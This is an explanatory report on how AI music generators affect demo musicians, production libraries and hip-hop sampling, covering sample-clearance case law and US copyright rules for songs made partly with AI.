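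If a composition earns its writers $30,000 in total and they split it equally, a writer who works with one co-writer and a producer gets $10,000. If the two writers skip the producer and split a $600 demo fee, each gets $14,700. A writer working alone with a $96 subscription keeps $29,904. These figures are invented, and in practice splits are negotiated and publishers also take a share.

On those figures working alone triples the writer's money, but only if the song gets recorded just as often. Before anyone knows whether there will be a cut, the expected income is

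chance of a cut × writer's share × what the composition earns.

Ignoring the small cost of the demo, a songwriter earns more on average by writing alone than by taking a third of a co-written song if the solo song is more than a third as likely to get a cut. If a song by all three writers had a 3% chance of a cut, the solo song would need a better than 1% chance.

A songwriter who can write a whole song alone, and who has been giving away a third of it to someone who programs the drums, has every reason to stop now that a generator can do that work. But collaborators contribute more than drum tracks. A co-writer may have a better ear for a chorus or may know the star, and either could easily triple the song's odds of success. A writer who needs help with the melody is in an even worse position, because a melody from the generator may not belong to anyone.

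The publisher Eric Olson calls Suno an "unlimited co-writer in the room" and encourages his writers to use it. Publishers also benefit because they don't have to give Suno a share of the song, as they would with a human co-writer.

### Who loses the fee

Studio assistants and musicians who made their living playing on demos are losing work, according to The Decoder's account of the Rolling Stone article. Ian Fitchuk, who won a Grammy for producing Kacey Musgraves's *Golden Hour*, remembers "a whole world where musicians were making six figures only playing demo scale", the union's standard rate for demo sessions. He has avoided Suno and worries about that income. Trannie Anderson, who has written for Lainey Wilson and Reba McEntire, calls the technology the last nail in the coffin for demo studios.

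Greenberg says publishers had already stopped paying for bands and demos, and a single track guy with a computer was doing work that had once taken a roomful of players. Harding writes that few Nashville professionals had tried AI music tools at the start of 2024, and that they took them up in earnest only in the second half of 2025. Much of the vanished world Fitchuk describes must have gone before then, so the generators can hardly have destroyed the band demo. They seem to be taking the work that replaced it, and the track guy, who is often a songwriter or touring guitarist on other days, is the person whose work they most directly threaten.

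Eastwood also says that colleagues are "not working as much", but he is talking mainly about mastering engineers and others who work on recordings after the session. His remark therefore supports the general worry more than it supports any claim about demos.

Two guitarists still get hired, but their work has changed. Greenberg has tried to reproduce the sound of an instrument that doesn't exist. The other guitarist is a touring player whose video the RealClearBooks songwriter had watched. A client sent the player an AI-generated guitar part as a reference, and it was so good that he wasn't sure he could match it. Both men used to be hired partly for their ideas. If the ideas are already on the demo, clients only need someone who can copy them, and may come to expect a lower price.

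Suno openly markets its editing program, Suno Studio, as a way to eliminate "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts", according to marketing copy quoted by Scientific American. That makes it hard for the company to argue that any loss of session work is accidental. But the copy doesn't show whether or how much session work has been lost, and many people who buy the program never hired session musicians.

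### Fears, forecasts and measured losses

There is much less data on this than testimony, and most of it measures worry. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters and composers, surveyed more than 2,600 of its members. *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music* reports that 79% were worried about competition from AI music and 76% thought AI could harm their livelihoods. Both figures were higher than in 2023. In a survey by the Independent Society of Musicians, 73% said unregulated generative AI threatened their ability to earn a living, according to Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026). Both organisations published their figures in January 2026 to press the British government on copyright.

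The society's figure comes from a joint report with other creative professions. The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers* reports lost work in the other professions. Nearly a third of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled, 58% of photographers had been affected, and more than half of authors had seen work disappear. For musicians, it reports only that 73% feel threatened. Perhaps musicians had lost less by then. Lost work is also harder for them to notice, because a demo player who isn't needed just doesn't get a call, whereas an illustrator gets an email cancelling a commission.

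A forecast of lost income is now repeated almost as fact. Fair Trade Music International's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024) reports that CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' societies, estimated in December 2024 that 24% of music creators' revenues would be "at risk" by 2028 if regulation didn't change. UN News (2026) reported that creators "could see their revenues fall by 24 per cent". Lili McGrady, whose company Humanable certifies music as human-made, conservatively estimated in Nashville Scene that at least 24% of royalties would be gone in two years because of AI music and streaming fraud. She appears to be using the same number. None of these figures is a measured loss, and royalties are a different kind of income from session fees.

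The survey that comes closest to measuring a collapse in musicians' income suggests there hasn't been one. *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026), by Moises and Water & Music, surveyed 1,525 musicians in November and December 2025. Among the 983 who earned money from music, 26% said AI had increased their income over the past year, fewer than 4% said it had reduced it, and 56% saw no change.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. Moises sells AI tools to musicians, and about 80% of the sample came from its own users and followers, who probably include few players who have lost their livelihood to AI. The question also covered all kinds of AI, and the most common use in the sample was separating a recording into stems, which doesn't replace a drummer. Session musicians were among the most common roles, but the survey gives no separate income figure for them.

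In the same survey, 19.7% of the 1,021 respondents who used AI, or about 200 people, said it had helped them cut spending on studio time or session musicians. Fewer than 40 people reported a fall in income. The two results are compatible if the savings are spread over many customers and the losses fall on a few players, most of whom weren't surveyed. But the question combined studios with musicians and didn't cover amounts, so the answers can't be used to estimate lost wages.

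The American Federation of Musicians, the musicians' union in the United States and Canada, has focused on payment for existing recordings. It sued Universal and Warner for breach of contract on 5 June 2026 (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Musicians' union sues Universal and Warner*). The complaint alleges that the labels licensed recordings for AI use without paying the union members who had played on them (Michigan Public, 2026, *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*). Since March the union has also been bargaining with the major labels over a new recording agreement, and Elsila (2026), in *Musicians Take On A.I*, lists consent and compensation among its demands. A victory would bring money to people who played on old records but would do very little for a young bass player whom nobody hires to play on demos.

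### Production music

Production music, the stock music that libraries license cheaply for television and online video, is probably more exposed than demo work. A successful demo leads to a session with human players, but a generated file can be the finished background music for a reality show, and few viewers will ask who played it. In Billboard's *Production Libraries Are Licensing to AI Companies*, one composer said the briefs already felt like prompts, with a type of programme and a string of adjectives. He added that few people want to do this work for ever, but that it pays the rent while they work towards something better.

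Some libraries have contributed to this themselves by licensing their catalogues to AI developers. The Production Music Association, their trade body, warns in *AI Training Licenses* that a system trained on library music will learn to produce that kind of music in enormous quantities, and that the training can't be undone once the licence fee has been spent. The composer in Billboard's article thought refusing was futile because somebody else would always take the deal.

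The Decoder, quoting the Rolling Stone article, describes the market as already practically "toast". Lewis says much the same of children's animation, where she sees "low-hanging fruit" for AI. The available figures are less conclusive. Berklee's *In Sync* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors, found that 32.7% had used AI-generated music as the final audio in something they published, which could mean once or every week. It also found that social platforms had overtaken traditional libraries as the main source of music for video, and that 83.7% of respondents had at some point picked a trending sound first and built a video around it. Libraries that are losing customers may therefore be losing them to trending songs as well as to Suno.

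Interspace Music's *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* (2026) seems to show much more resistance, with only 6.7% of creators accepting fully AI-generated content. Uppbeat supplies creative assets to such people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The two surveys needn't conflict, since someone can dislike wholly artificial videos and still put a generated guitar loop under holiday footage. The libraries' yearly licensing income would settle the matter, but neither survey includes it.

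### Whether cheap demos open the trade

Defenders of AI demos reply that the old system kept people out. Reaves had a publishing deal and still couldn't afford to demo most of what she wrote. Welton (2025), an amateur, used to send home recordings to TAXI, a service that passes songs on to music companies, and its judges often liked the songs but found the recordings inadequate. He can now use Suno to present a song as he always meant it to sound. This is a real gain for writers with no money and no friends in a band. They were never going to pay track guys for demos, so it would be odd to ask them to go without in order to protect those fees.

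Parkinson's disease has left Samuel Smith, a London songwriter, largely unable to play the guitar. For "Horizon", an instrumental on his second album, he hummed rough melodies into his phone and used AI generators to turn them into arrangements, so that he could show the musicians what he wanted. The musicians then recorded the piece, Fortune (2026) reports. Without the AI demo, they might have had nothing to record.

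For writers trying to sell songs, the benefit of AI demos depends partly on what other writers do. The RealClearBooks songwriter describes an evening at the Nashville Songwriters Association when about a hundred people queued to play a song to a publisher's representative, and fifty got in. The representative listened to the first ninety seconds of each song and would take away perhaps half a dozen. Several of the demos were plainly from Suno, and at least one was a superb recording of a bad song. A man in the audience muttered that he had known within ten seconds.

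A polished demo may well win one of the six places if only one person in that room has one, but if all fifty do, there are still six places and the polish no longer helps the publisher choose. Somebody who turns up with a guitar and a voice memo may then be worse off than before. The publisher may also learn to judge songs apart from their production, in which case the better songs should win more often, and the system would be fairer than when $500 bought an advantage.

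AI demos don't help newcomers who play instead of write. Harding calls demo players a "farm team" where future session musicians get their practice, and fears a shortage of talent if it disappears. The RealClearBooks songwriter replaced Suno's singer with their own voice on the pop-country song but kept the generated band. For another demo, the songwriter went to the house of a friend, one of Nashville's leading guitarists, who played guitar and mandolin. Guitarists new to the city don't have friends like that yet, and newcomers used to meet them at demo sessions.

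## AI-generated retro samples in hip-hop

Hip-hop producers can save much more money by generating samples than songwriters save by generating demos, because clearing a sample from an old record can cost a large part of the new song's income.

### From record to loop

To sample a record, a producer copies a passage, often a bar or two with few instruments, into a computer or hardware sampler. The producer can loop the passage or chop it into pieces and rearrange them, usually at a different speed or pitch. The producer then adds new drums and bass, and the rapper performs over them. Sampling let people who had a good ear but played no instrument make hits out of jazz, rock and funk (Fortune, 2023). According to Rolling Stone, 95% of the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) is samples. The album would probably cost millions under today's rules, according to Fortune.

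Finding a passage to sample can take longer than using it, while a producer with an AI generator can just ask for horns and no drums. For *What Does Sampling Mean in An Era of Instant Music Generation?*, Rancic interviewed Travis John, a Toronto musician who looks for samples on YouTube, and Parker Thiessen, an Edmonton musician who searches thrift shops and dollar bins, listening for the moment when a single instrument comes in. The dance producer Todd Edwards told The Ringer that he had often given up on otherwise good passages because of a loud snare drum in the middle, until stem separators let him remove it.

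### What clearance costs

Clearing a sample takes two permissions, each with its own price. The owner of the recording, usually a label, typically wants an advance (an upfront payment) and often a royalty. The publisher of the old song wants an advance and a share of the new composition. Neither price is fixed, because both owners are free to refuse and can ask for any amount.

The Ringer's interviews show how badly clearing samples can go. In the 1980s the label Tommy Boy considered releasing a collage by the duo Double Dee and Steinski and asked for a list of its samples. There were 45 or 50, and the label gave up after three or four. The rap group People Under the Stairs first tried to clear samples for a 2002 album and cleared only one, from a record owned by a bowling-ball company. Sting ended up with most of the publishing for two hits that sampled him, Diddy's "I'll Be Missing You"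 and Juice WRLD's "Lucid Dreams".

Old records can also contain samples of older ones. The Houston rapper Monaleo built "Beating Down Yo Block" on a local hit by Yungstar. Yungstar had sampled Kris Kross, who had sampled the Notorious B.I.G., who had sampled Isaac Hayes's version of a song that Dionne Warwick sang first. So Monaleo shares her writing credit with Burt Bacharach, among others. Yungstar cleared his song without trouble, but the Kris Kross sample meant that Sony was involved too.

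Toby Oniyitan, who runs the label that worked on Monaleo's song, says that clearance can also take months, but a track has to come out while people online are excited about it. The rapper and producer Thes One, of People Under the Stairs, says that rising clearance prices in the 1990s created a class system in which P. Diddy could afford to clear ridiculously expensive samples, while smaller acts had to make records without any.

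### The court rulings behind it

Before 1991, many producers sampled without asking permission. That year the rapper Biz Markie released "Alone Again", which used three words and, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), about 20 seconds of Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)". Biz Markie's lawyers had written to O'Sullivan's brother, who was also his agent, asking for terms. O'Sullivan refused, but the album with the song came out anyway.

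In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* (1991), the federal judge Kevin Thomas Duffy opened his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal", granted an injunction and referred the defendants to prosecutors. He called the argument that others in rap did the same thing "totally specious". He treated the lawyers' letter as the most persuasive evidence that the copyrights were valid, since nobody would offer to pay for a song without an owner. The case ended with what sources called a "substantial" payment to O'Sullivan. Producers then had to clear samples they would once have used freely, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman.

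Duffy's ruling did not settle how short a sample must be to need no permission. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered N.W.A's use of a two-second Funkadelic guitar passage in "100 Miles and Runnin'". According to Quimbee's *Bridgeport Music, Inc. v. Dimension Films*, N.W.A lowered the passage's pitch and looped it for seven seconds. The court decided that any unlicensed sample of a recording infringes copyright, however brief, and wrote, "Get a license or do not sample". Musicologize's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* notes that the rule applies in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, including Nashville.

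In *VMG Salsoul v. Madonna* (2016), the Ninth Circuit disagreed with the Sixth Circuit. The producer of Madonna's "Vogue" had allegedly taken a 0.23-second horn hit from an older record and altered it. The court held that copying too slight for a general audience to recognise does not infringe a recording, just as it does not infringe any other work. One judge dissented and would have followed the Sixth Circuit, according to Justia's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* (2016). Campbell (2019), in *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*, points out that Nashville and Los Angeles, the country's two largest concentrations of music jobs, now have opposite rules. The Supreme Court had not settled the conflict by 2026, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*. Looping two recognisable bars of a soul record under a whole song requires a licence in both cities.

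Both courts were arguing over a sentence in section 114(b) of the Copyright Act that also matters a great deal for AI. Under that sentence, quoted in Law Journal Newsletters (2016), the owner of a recording has no rights over another recording that consists entirely of independently recorded sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate those in the copyrighted sound recording". A band can therefore copy the sound of a 1971 record as closely as it likes without infringing the recording.

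The Sixth Circuit reasoned that if a recording made *entirely* of new sounds doesn't infringe, a recording that contains any part of the old one must. But a rule that makes all imitations legal doesn't make all actual copying illegal. Venable (2016) notes that the leading copyright treatise called the court's reading a "logical fallacy". In a comment on the case, Charles Cronin doubts that the owner of a recording should have an absolute monopoly on one way of producing certain sounds. Even the Sixth Circuit accepted that musicians may recreate a sound in the studio.

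### Replaying the part, or buying a new one

Producers reused passages from old records without the label's permission long before music generators existed. The simplest way is to hire players to perform the passage again, because the producer then owns the new recording. The melody and chords still belong to the songwriters, so the producer still needs permission from the publisher, which takes a share and often charges more than the label would have.

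A producer who wants to avoid both needs music that sounds old but isn't. Some composers record such music specifically for sampling. The Toronto producer Frank Dukes built a library of new pieces for other producers to sample as they would an old record. The producer still has to pay the composer, who may want a share of the song but is easy to find and wants to license the music. Services such as Tracklib also offer real records that producers can clear through the site.

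Others stopped sampling, or hid it. The Ringer connects the rise of synthesizer-based production by Timbaland, the Neptunes and Swizz Beatz with the cost of clearance. Edwards cut records into fragments so small that labels were unlikely to recognise them. Hiding samples this way has become less safe. By July 2023 a group of fans, helped by Google's song-recognition software, believed they had found the last unidentified sample in "Face to Face", a track he made with Daft Punk. When Tracklib wrote about the group, seven producers sent Thes One the article. An AI-generated horn line has no source record for these fans to find.

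### What a generator changes

In the table, a producer wants two bars of soul music for a song whose composition will earn $50,000. The amounts are hypothetical, except for the $96 subscription that Maggie Reaves pays in Nashville, and exclude any royalty to the owner of the old recording.

| | Cleared soul sample | Replayed part | AI-generated sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months | A day in the studio, then two months for the publisher | An afternoon |
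| Paid up front | $5,000 to the label, $5,000 to the publisher | $1,000 to players, $5,000 to the publisher | $96 for a year |
| Share of the composition given up | 40% | 40% | None |
| Left for the new song's writers | $25,000 | $29,000 | $49,904 |
| Main legal risk | Refusal, or an owner nobody found | Refusal by the publisher | An accidental copy, and doubtful ownership |

The publisher's $5,000 is an advance on its 40%, so it counts only once. On these figures, replaying the part saves $4,000 and generating it saves almost $25,000. Most of the difference is the publisher's share of the composition, which replaying doesn't reduce.

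Music written for sampling competes more closely with AI-generated samples. If its composer charged $100 and took 20%, the new song's writers would keep $39,900. Composers who write imitation soul could have the most to lose, since they sell what the generator makes. The Decoder reports that producers are replacing hired studio musicians as well as real soul records.

The comparison assumes the song earns the same with either sample, which is often untrue. If a famous sample doubled the song's earnings to $100,000, the writers would keep $55,000 after clearance, more than they would with the generated one. Oniyitan similarly says that a sample that makes a song hot still pays for itself. Generators compete mainly with obscure records, because they can supply the warmth of an old record but not listeners' memories of it.

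Using an AI-generated sample instead of one from a record reduces the legal risk but does not remove it. If the generator has produced new sound, section 114(b) should protect a passage that merely resembles old recordings. But the section covers only recordings, so a passage that happens to repeat the tune of an existing song can still infringe the composition. The producer may not know that it does, whereas a producer who samples a record knows whose it is. A court also might not consider the sound "independent" if the model had memorised part of a recording and reproduced it.

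Deborah Mannis-Gardner, who clears samples for Drake and Kendrick Lamar, takes a much stricter view. The Ringer asked her about a beat that seems to sample Earth, Wind & Fire but isn't based on any of their songs. She replied that the producer would have to license every song the AI had used to imitate the band, as well as the resulting track. Her position is hard to reconcile with the right to imitate a recording, but it makes more sense as an argument about training, where developers do copy recordings. Mixmag's *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer* reports that a data leak revealed more than two million music clips in Suno's training material. The labels' lawsuits over training are against the companies that make the generators, not the producers who use them, but a producer could still end up with a sample from a model that a court later finds unlawful.

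Suno's free version did not include commercial rights as of May 2026, according to Contrary Research. A teenager who used it to make a beat would not have the right to sell that beat to a label. A plan costing $8 a month would have provided that right. Who owns an AI-generated sample, if anyone does, is a separate question.

### "BBL Drizzy"

The best-documented AI-generated sample on a major release began as a joke. In spring 2024, while the rappers Drake and Kendrick Lamar were trading insults in songs, the comedy writer Willonius Hatcher wrote lyrics about a rumour that Drake had had a Brazilian butt lift. *AI-generated 'BBL Drizzy' started as a Drake joke* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that he put the words into Udio, which set them to music with a vintage-sounding soul voice. Hatcher, who is not a musician, said that without AI he would have needed a seventies-style singer, a band and a studio,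 and that the song "just wouldn't have happened".

The producer Metro Boomin, who was also feuding with Drake, remixed the song and offered $10,000 and a free beat to whoever rapped best over it. The remix soon spread widely, reaching baseball stadiums and at least one convent. In late May, Drake rapped over the sample on "U My Everything", a track with Sexyy Red.

Joseph Fishman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Roytburg that a song made completely by AI is in the public domain, so anyone can sample it for free. But Hatcher had written the words of "BBL Drizzy". Drake and Sexyy Red's lawyers therefore agreed with Hatcher's lawyers, Donald Woodard and Uwonda Carter, to give him a cash advance and a share of the publishing income from "U My Everything". The amount is confidential. Hatcher called the deal "very fair". Woodard said they settled the details only after the track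 was out.

Roytburg describes this as the first clearance of a sample from an AI-generated track. The terms look quite traditional, with an advance and a share of the publishing, and Hatcher got them because he wrote the lyrics, the only part of the song Udio didn't make. By Fishman's account, there would have been nothing to license if he had asked for an instrumental or let Udio write the words, and the same applies to a producer who generates two bars of wordless horns.

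The case shows that an AI-generated sample can end up on a star's record, but it is a poor example of the practice Young Guru describes. Drake used "BBL Drizzy" because it was already widely known, and it had a named author who wanted the credit. An ordinary AI-generated sample is useful because it is unfamiliar and nobody will ask to be paid for it.

The music lawyer Gary Greenstein expected people who sell beats on the side to lose that income to AI. Niki Zahedi, an executive at a management company, agreed that AI could remove many of the difficulties of clearing samples, but pointed out that many samples are clips of famous songs, which a generator cannot legally supply.

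### Young Guru's estimate

Young Guru's estimate of "more than half" covers only sample-based hip-hop. Much rap uses synthesizers and drum machines with no samples. If a fifth of new hip-hop tracks used samples, "more than half" of those would be a little over 10% of the total. The Decoder restated his estimate in a subheading as more than half of sample-based tracks being "reportedly AI-generated", which sounds as though a generator made the whole track. In the records Young Guru was describing, a person may still have chopped the sample, programmed the drums and written the rap.

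He is well placed to notice a change because he meets both established producers and students. He has worked with Jay-Z for about a quarter of a century and has taught or lectured at several universities. But he can't hear most of the hip-hop that people make, and it isn't clear whether he meant released songs or the much larger number of beats that producers send to rappers. A good AI-generated sample also sounds like an old record, so he, like any engineer, will miss some unless producers tell him, and he may mistake a real but obscure record for an AI imitation. His figure could therefore be too high or too low.

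When a fake Jay-Z verse spread online in March 2023, Young Guru wrote that "you can't stop technology" but that artists' rights needed protection, as Hypefresh reported. Later that year, Timbaland announced a program that would let young rappers perform in the voices of dead stars. Young Guru called the idea dangerous and corny, and wrote, "I will be on the side of the Luddites." His public plea over Timbaland's AI artist in 2025 was at least his third objection. Timbaland answered that he still worked with real artists and did not train AI models on their work, according to HotNewHipHop's *Young Guru Rips Timbaland's A.I. Entertainment Company, Timbo Reacts*.

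In Okayplayer's *Young Guru, Hip-Hop's Tech-Forward Innovator, Shares His Concerns with AI*, Young Guru says he is "very much a tech-forward person" and does not object to experts who use AI to supplement their skills. He worries about beginners who use it instead of learning any skills. He still expects some of them to succeed, because listeners care about the song and not about how somebody made it. Asked about people who feel they have to use AI to keep up, he replies that if the person across the street gets a gun, he has to get one too.

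In 2023 he was already predicting something like what he now says has happened. He understood the incentives early, but he may also be quick to see what he has long expected. He admitted at the time that he hadn't yet listened to much AI music.

A few well-known rappers have since confirmed that they use AI in their music. *26 Rappers on Using AI in Music* (Johri and Rivera, 2026) quotes Dr. Dre as saying that he uses AI "as a tool to see what it would do with what I just did". Tyga says AI helped create guitar solos and 1980s synthesizer sounds on his album *$tarface*. Neither describes making a fake soul record, and even if they did, two examples would be too few to support the figure of "more than half".

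### The Rap Fame survey

The closest thing to a count seems to contradict Young Guru. Rap Fame, which runs an app for recording and sharing rap songs, surveyed about 1,500 of its users in early spring 2026. Rap Fame's *The Rap Report* (2026) found that 75.2% used no AI in making tracks, 18.8% used it sometimes and 4.6% were not sure. It puts the share who used AI regularly at 2%, although the other figures leave room for only 1.4%. Either figure amounts to no more than about 30 people.

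Rap Fame describes these people as more serious than hobbyists but unlikely to make a full living from music, unlike the people Young Guru works with. Few of them have a label that would demand clearance. Someone who puts a song on an app for friends can loop a soul record without permission and will probably never hear from the owner, so a generator saves them little trouble. A professional producer with a major-label release coming has a much stronger reason to use one.

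They also make different music. Trap was the most common style, at 25.4%, followed by drill at 20%, while boom bap, the style most closely tied to looped soul and jazz records, came to 8.6%. Suppose, very roughly, that only the boom-bap artists worked with samples. If more than half of them used AI-generated ones, that would be something over 4% of the sample, and about 20% said they used AI at least sometimes. The survey and Young Guru's estimate could both be right, even about the same group of people. (Trap producers sample too, and an artist who uses AI may be writing lyrics with it, so this shows only that the numbers don't clash.)

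Many rappers also choose a beat that somebody else made. They can truthfully say they don't use AI even if the beat contains an AI-generated horn section, much as Kenny Chesney could bring a Suno demo to the studio without knowing what it was. Some of those who were "not sure" may have had this in mind. Because Rap Fame's users prize authenticity, a few may also have been reluctant to admit using AI, even in a survey.

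Rap Fame contrasts its result with a Water & Music survey in which most musicians in other genres used AI. That survey included tools such as stem separators, which many producers may not think of as "using AI". Rap Fame also has an interest in presenting its community as unusually human. Hypebot's *Rap Fame's 2026 Report* (2026) went further, stating in its headline that 75% of "rappers" reject AI "for authenticity". Rap Fame's survey covered users of one app, and the motive is the company's own explanation.

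The survey is good evidence that most semi-professional rappers don't think of themselves as AI users. It has little bearing on what producers do for major labels. The only available figure for that is Young Guru's impression.

### Whether it is still sampling

Many producers who dislike AI-generated samples would dislike them even if the law were settled. Travis John calls finding the right sound for a song about a relationship "the greatest joy" and the idea of replacing the search with a subscription "just disgusting". Thiessen says that when he recognises an obscure sample in someone else's music, he feels kinship with that person, who must have gone through the same channels to find it. Nobody can have that experience with a newly generated passage, because nobody had to search for it.

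AI-generated retro samples also raise the issue of credit. *Paul's Boutique* is full of other people's playing, and fans have listed the records it came from. *From Mozart to Hip-Hop*, a law review article, describes rap artists as sampling to pay homage to earlier musicians and comment on them. A sample can lead a listener to a soul singer whom radio stations stopped playing decades ago. An AI-generated sample uses the sounds that such singers, most of them Black, developed, but doesn't lead listeners back to any of them. Hearing Things' *Attention Hip-Hop* quotes the writer Kemi Olivia-Alemoru on "the hunger to profit from Black culture while shortchanging Black people". She was writing about FN Meka, a virtual rapper that Capitol Records signed in 2022 and dropped within two weeks, but the complaint arguably fits retro samples better, since their whole appeal is that they sound like particular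 Black musicians of a particular time.

Defenders usually reply that sampling has always changed with its tools. Noel-Hirst, Saitis and Bryan-Kinns, in *Sampling the Latent Space*, trace it from tape through vinyl and digital samplers to software that recombines tiny grains of sound. Dr. Dre says that people who oppose AI sound like those who would have opposed the drum machine. *AI is the infinite sampler* welcomes the end of most of the headaches of finding, editing and clearing samples. Young Guru himself recalls critics saying that hip-hop wasn't music because its makers played no instruments and were "just cutting and pasting".

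The history is right, but it doesn't settle the argument, because generators differ from the earlier tools. Tape machines and digital samplers start from a particular recording, whereas a generator's output may not come from any one recording. A drum machine could put a drummer out of work, but unlike a generator, it didn't need millions of other people's songs to function. Paste's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out against their catalogs being used* (2026) reports that the singer SZA and the producer Kenny Beats objected in June 2026 after using a tool that shows which songs developers trained generators on.

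Noel-Hirst and colleagues saw the disagreement during a year of attending events where London musicians play each other short pieces made from samples. One participant had used an AI tool to recreate a recording of another participant's relative singing. The audience liked the piece before they learned how it was made. Afterwards, some called it cheating and "no longer a sample anymore", while others thought it innovative.

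How much is lost when a producer generates a sample may depend partly on its length. Two of the seven musicians the researchers interviewed said that the shorter a fragment is, the less of its cultural history it carries, until it is only a piece of sound. On that view, little is lost when a producer generates a quarter-second horn hit like the one in "Vogue". More is lost with a four-bar vocal loop, because the producer mostly wanted the singer and the sound of the room.

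The loss of income is harder to judge than the loss of credit. Clearance fees go to whoever now owns the copyrights in the recording and the composition, often a label or a publisher. The players on a 1971 session usually owned neither. Thes One describes reissue label owners who learned from fans which obscure records producers had sampled, bought the publishing from the original artists for relatively little cash, and then threatened the producers with lawsuits. Some AI-generated samples must replace samples that nobody would have cleared or that a small producer could never have afforded, and in those cases the old musicians lose no income.

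When a producer uses an AI-generated sample instead of a record they would otherwise have licensed, someone loses an advance and a share of the song. Sometimes that person is an elderly songwriter, for whom one placement on a hit would matter more than years of streaming royalties. No available figures show how often this happens.

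## Who owns a song made partly with AI

In the United States, copyright covers only what a human created. A producer who builds a hit on an AI-generated horn line can make money from the song without owning the copyright in the horn line.

### The human authorship rule

The rule that copyright requires a human author is much older than AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) derives it from the Constitution, which lets Congress give "authors" exclusive rights in their writings. The Supreme Court has described an author as the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. Copyright does not cover the idea itself, which anyone may use.

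Using a machine doesn't rule out authorship. In an 1884 case over a portrait photograph, the defendant argued that a camera had made the picture, not a person. The Supreme Court sided with the photographer, who had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and arranged the scene. The Court has since called the necessary level of creativity "extremely low", and a simple tune easily meets it. But effort alone doesn't count, so a songwriter doesn't become an author just by spending a weekend typing prompts.

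A federal court first applied the human authorship rule to AI in 2023. The applicant had told the Copyright Office that a computer made his picture autonomously, so the judge readily found that it had no human author. An appeals court agreed in March 2025. Songwriters are rarely in that position because they nearly always contribute something to the song.

Two older disputes about human helpers are closer to their situation. In one, an organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed directions, which an appeals court treated as mere ideas. In the other, a map compiler gave a printer such exact instructions that the printer only had to transcribe, so the compiler remained the author. Someone who prompts a music generator is more like the organisation. Universal Music similarly told the Office that someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key"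 doesn't become its co-writer.

### Prompts, uploads and edits

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author, because the program determines too much of the result (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). The Office illustrated this with a picture of a cat. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, so the program supplied them, along with an incongruous human hand.

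Music prompts leave even more open. A request for traditional country with a male voice and a nineties feel doesn't specify a single note. Udio told users in its guide that no text prompt can fully define a piece of music, because the same words describe an infinite number of possible tracks. Universal quoted the guide to the Copyright Office. It is good evidence because the admission runs against Udio's interest in making its customers feel like composers.

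The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued to the U.S. Copyright Office for a more generous rule, under which a person who instructs a generator in enough detail would count as the author. The Authors Guild thought the results were usually too unpredictable for that. The Guild's argument seems stronger for songs, since the same prompt produces a different song each time. The Office also rejected the idea that repeatedly revising a prompt makes the user an author. But it left room to change its mind if future tools give users enough control, as the law firm Reed Smith points out.

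Uploading one's own work gives a much stronger claim to copyright than describing what one wants. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a picture by hand and fed it into an image generator with a text prompt. The Copyright Office accepted that people can own the parts of their own work that remain perceptible in the output. According to the Copyright Alliance, it did so partly because an upload narrows the range of foreseeable results. By the same reasoning, a songwriter who uploads a voice memo of a melody keeps the copyright in that melody when Suno adds a backing band. A chord part played on a keyboard and entered as MIDI should also be protected if it is original enough and still audible.

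Copyright also covers a person's creative selection and arrangement of AI-generated material, and creative changes to it. The Nashville songwriter who cut together the best parts of two Suno versions probably has a claim to that arrangement, though not to the AI-generated playing in it.

If a songwriter listens to an AI-generated version for ideas but uses none of it in the song, the U.S. Copyright Office treats the song as entirely human-written. Teddy Swims can use AI to hear his ballad as a country song without losing any rights in the ballad.

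### Registering a song

A song has copyright from the moment someone writes it down or records it, but American owners have to register it before they can sue. In March 2023, U.S. Copyright Office guidance told applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that makes up more than a trivial amount of a work, and to describe briefly what the human author contributed. By January 2025 the office had registered hundreds of such works, but the registrations cover only the human part.

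The duty to disclose covers what is in the work, not every tool used to make it. If a star's band records a human-written song from scratch after hearing a Suno demo, there is normally nothing to disclose. If the writers kept a whole bridge that Suno generated, they should disclose it in their claim to the composition. An AI lead vocal should be disclosed in the claim to the recording.

An applicant who doesn't disclose AI-generated material may lose the registration. Kashtanova registered a comic book without mentioning that an image generator had made the pictures. When the Copyright Office found out, it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one for the text and the arrangement of words and images. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly, rather than by honest mistake, gave inaccurate information and the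 Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. It is unclear how often a court would disregard a songwriter's registration on this basis, because the Office would usually have registered the human parts anyway.

The Copyright Office relies largely on what applicants tell it, so undisclosed AI use may go unnoticed for years. It is most likely to come out if a song earns enough to be worth a lawsuit, because the other side's lawyers can then demand the session files and question the writers under oath.

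### What the collecting societies accept

Songwriters also register their work with a collecting society, which gathers royalties when radio stations, venues and streaming services play it. ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada adopted matching policies on AI, which BMI (2025) announced on 28 October. The three societies accept compositions that combine AI-generated musical content with human authorship, but reject those made entirely by AI.

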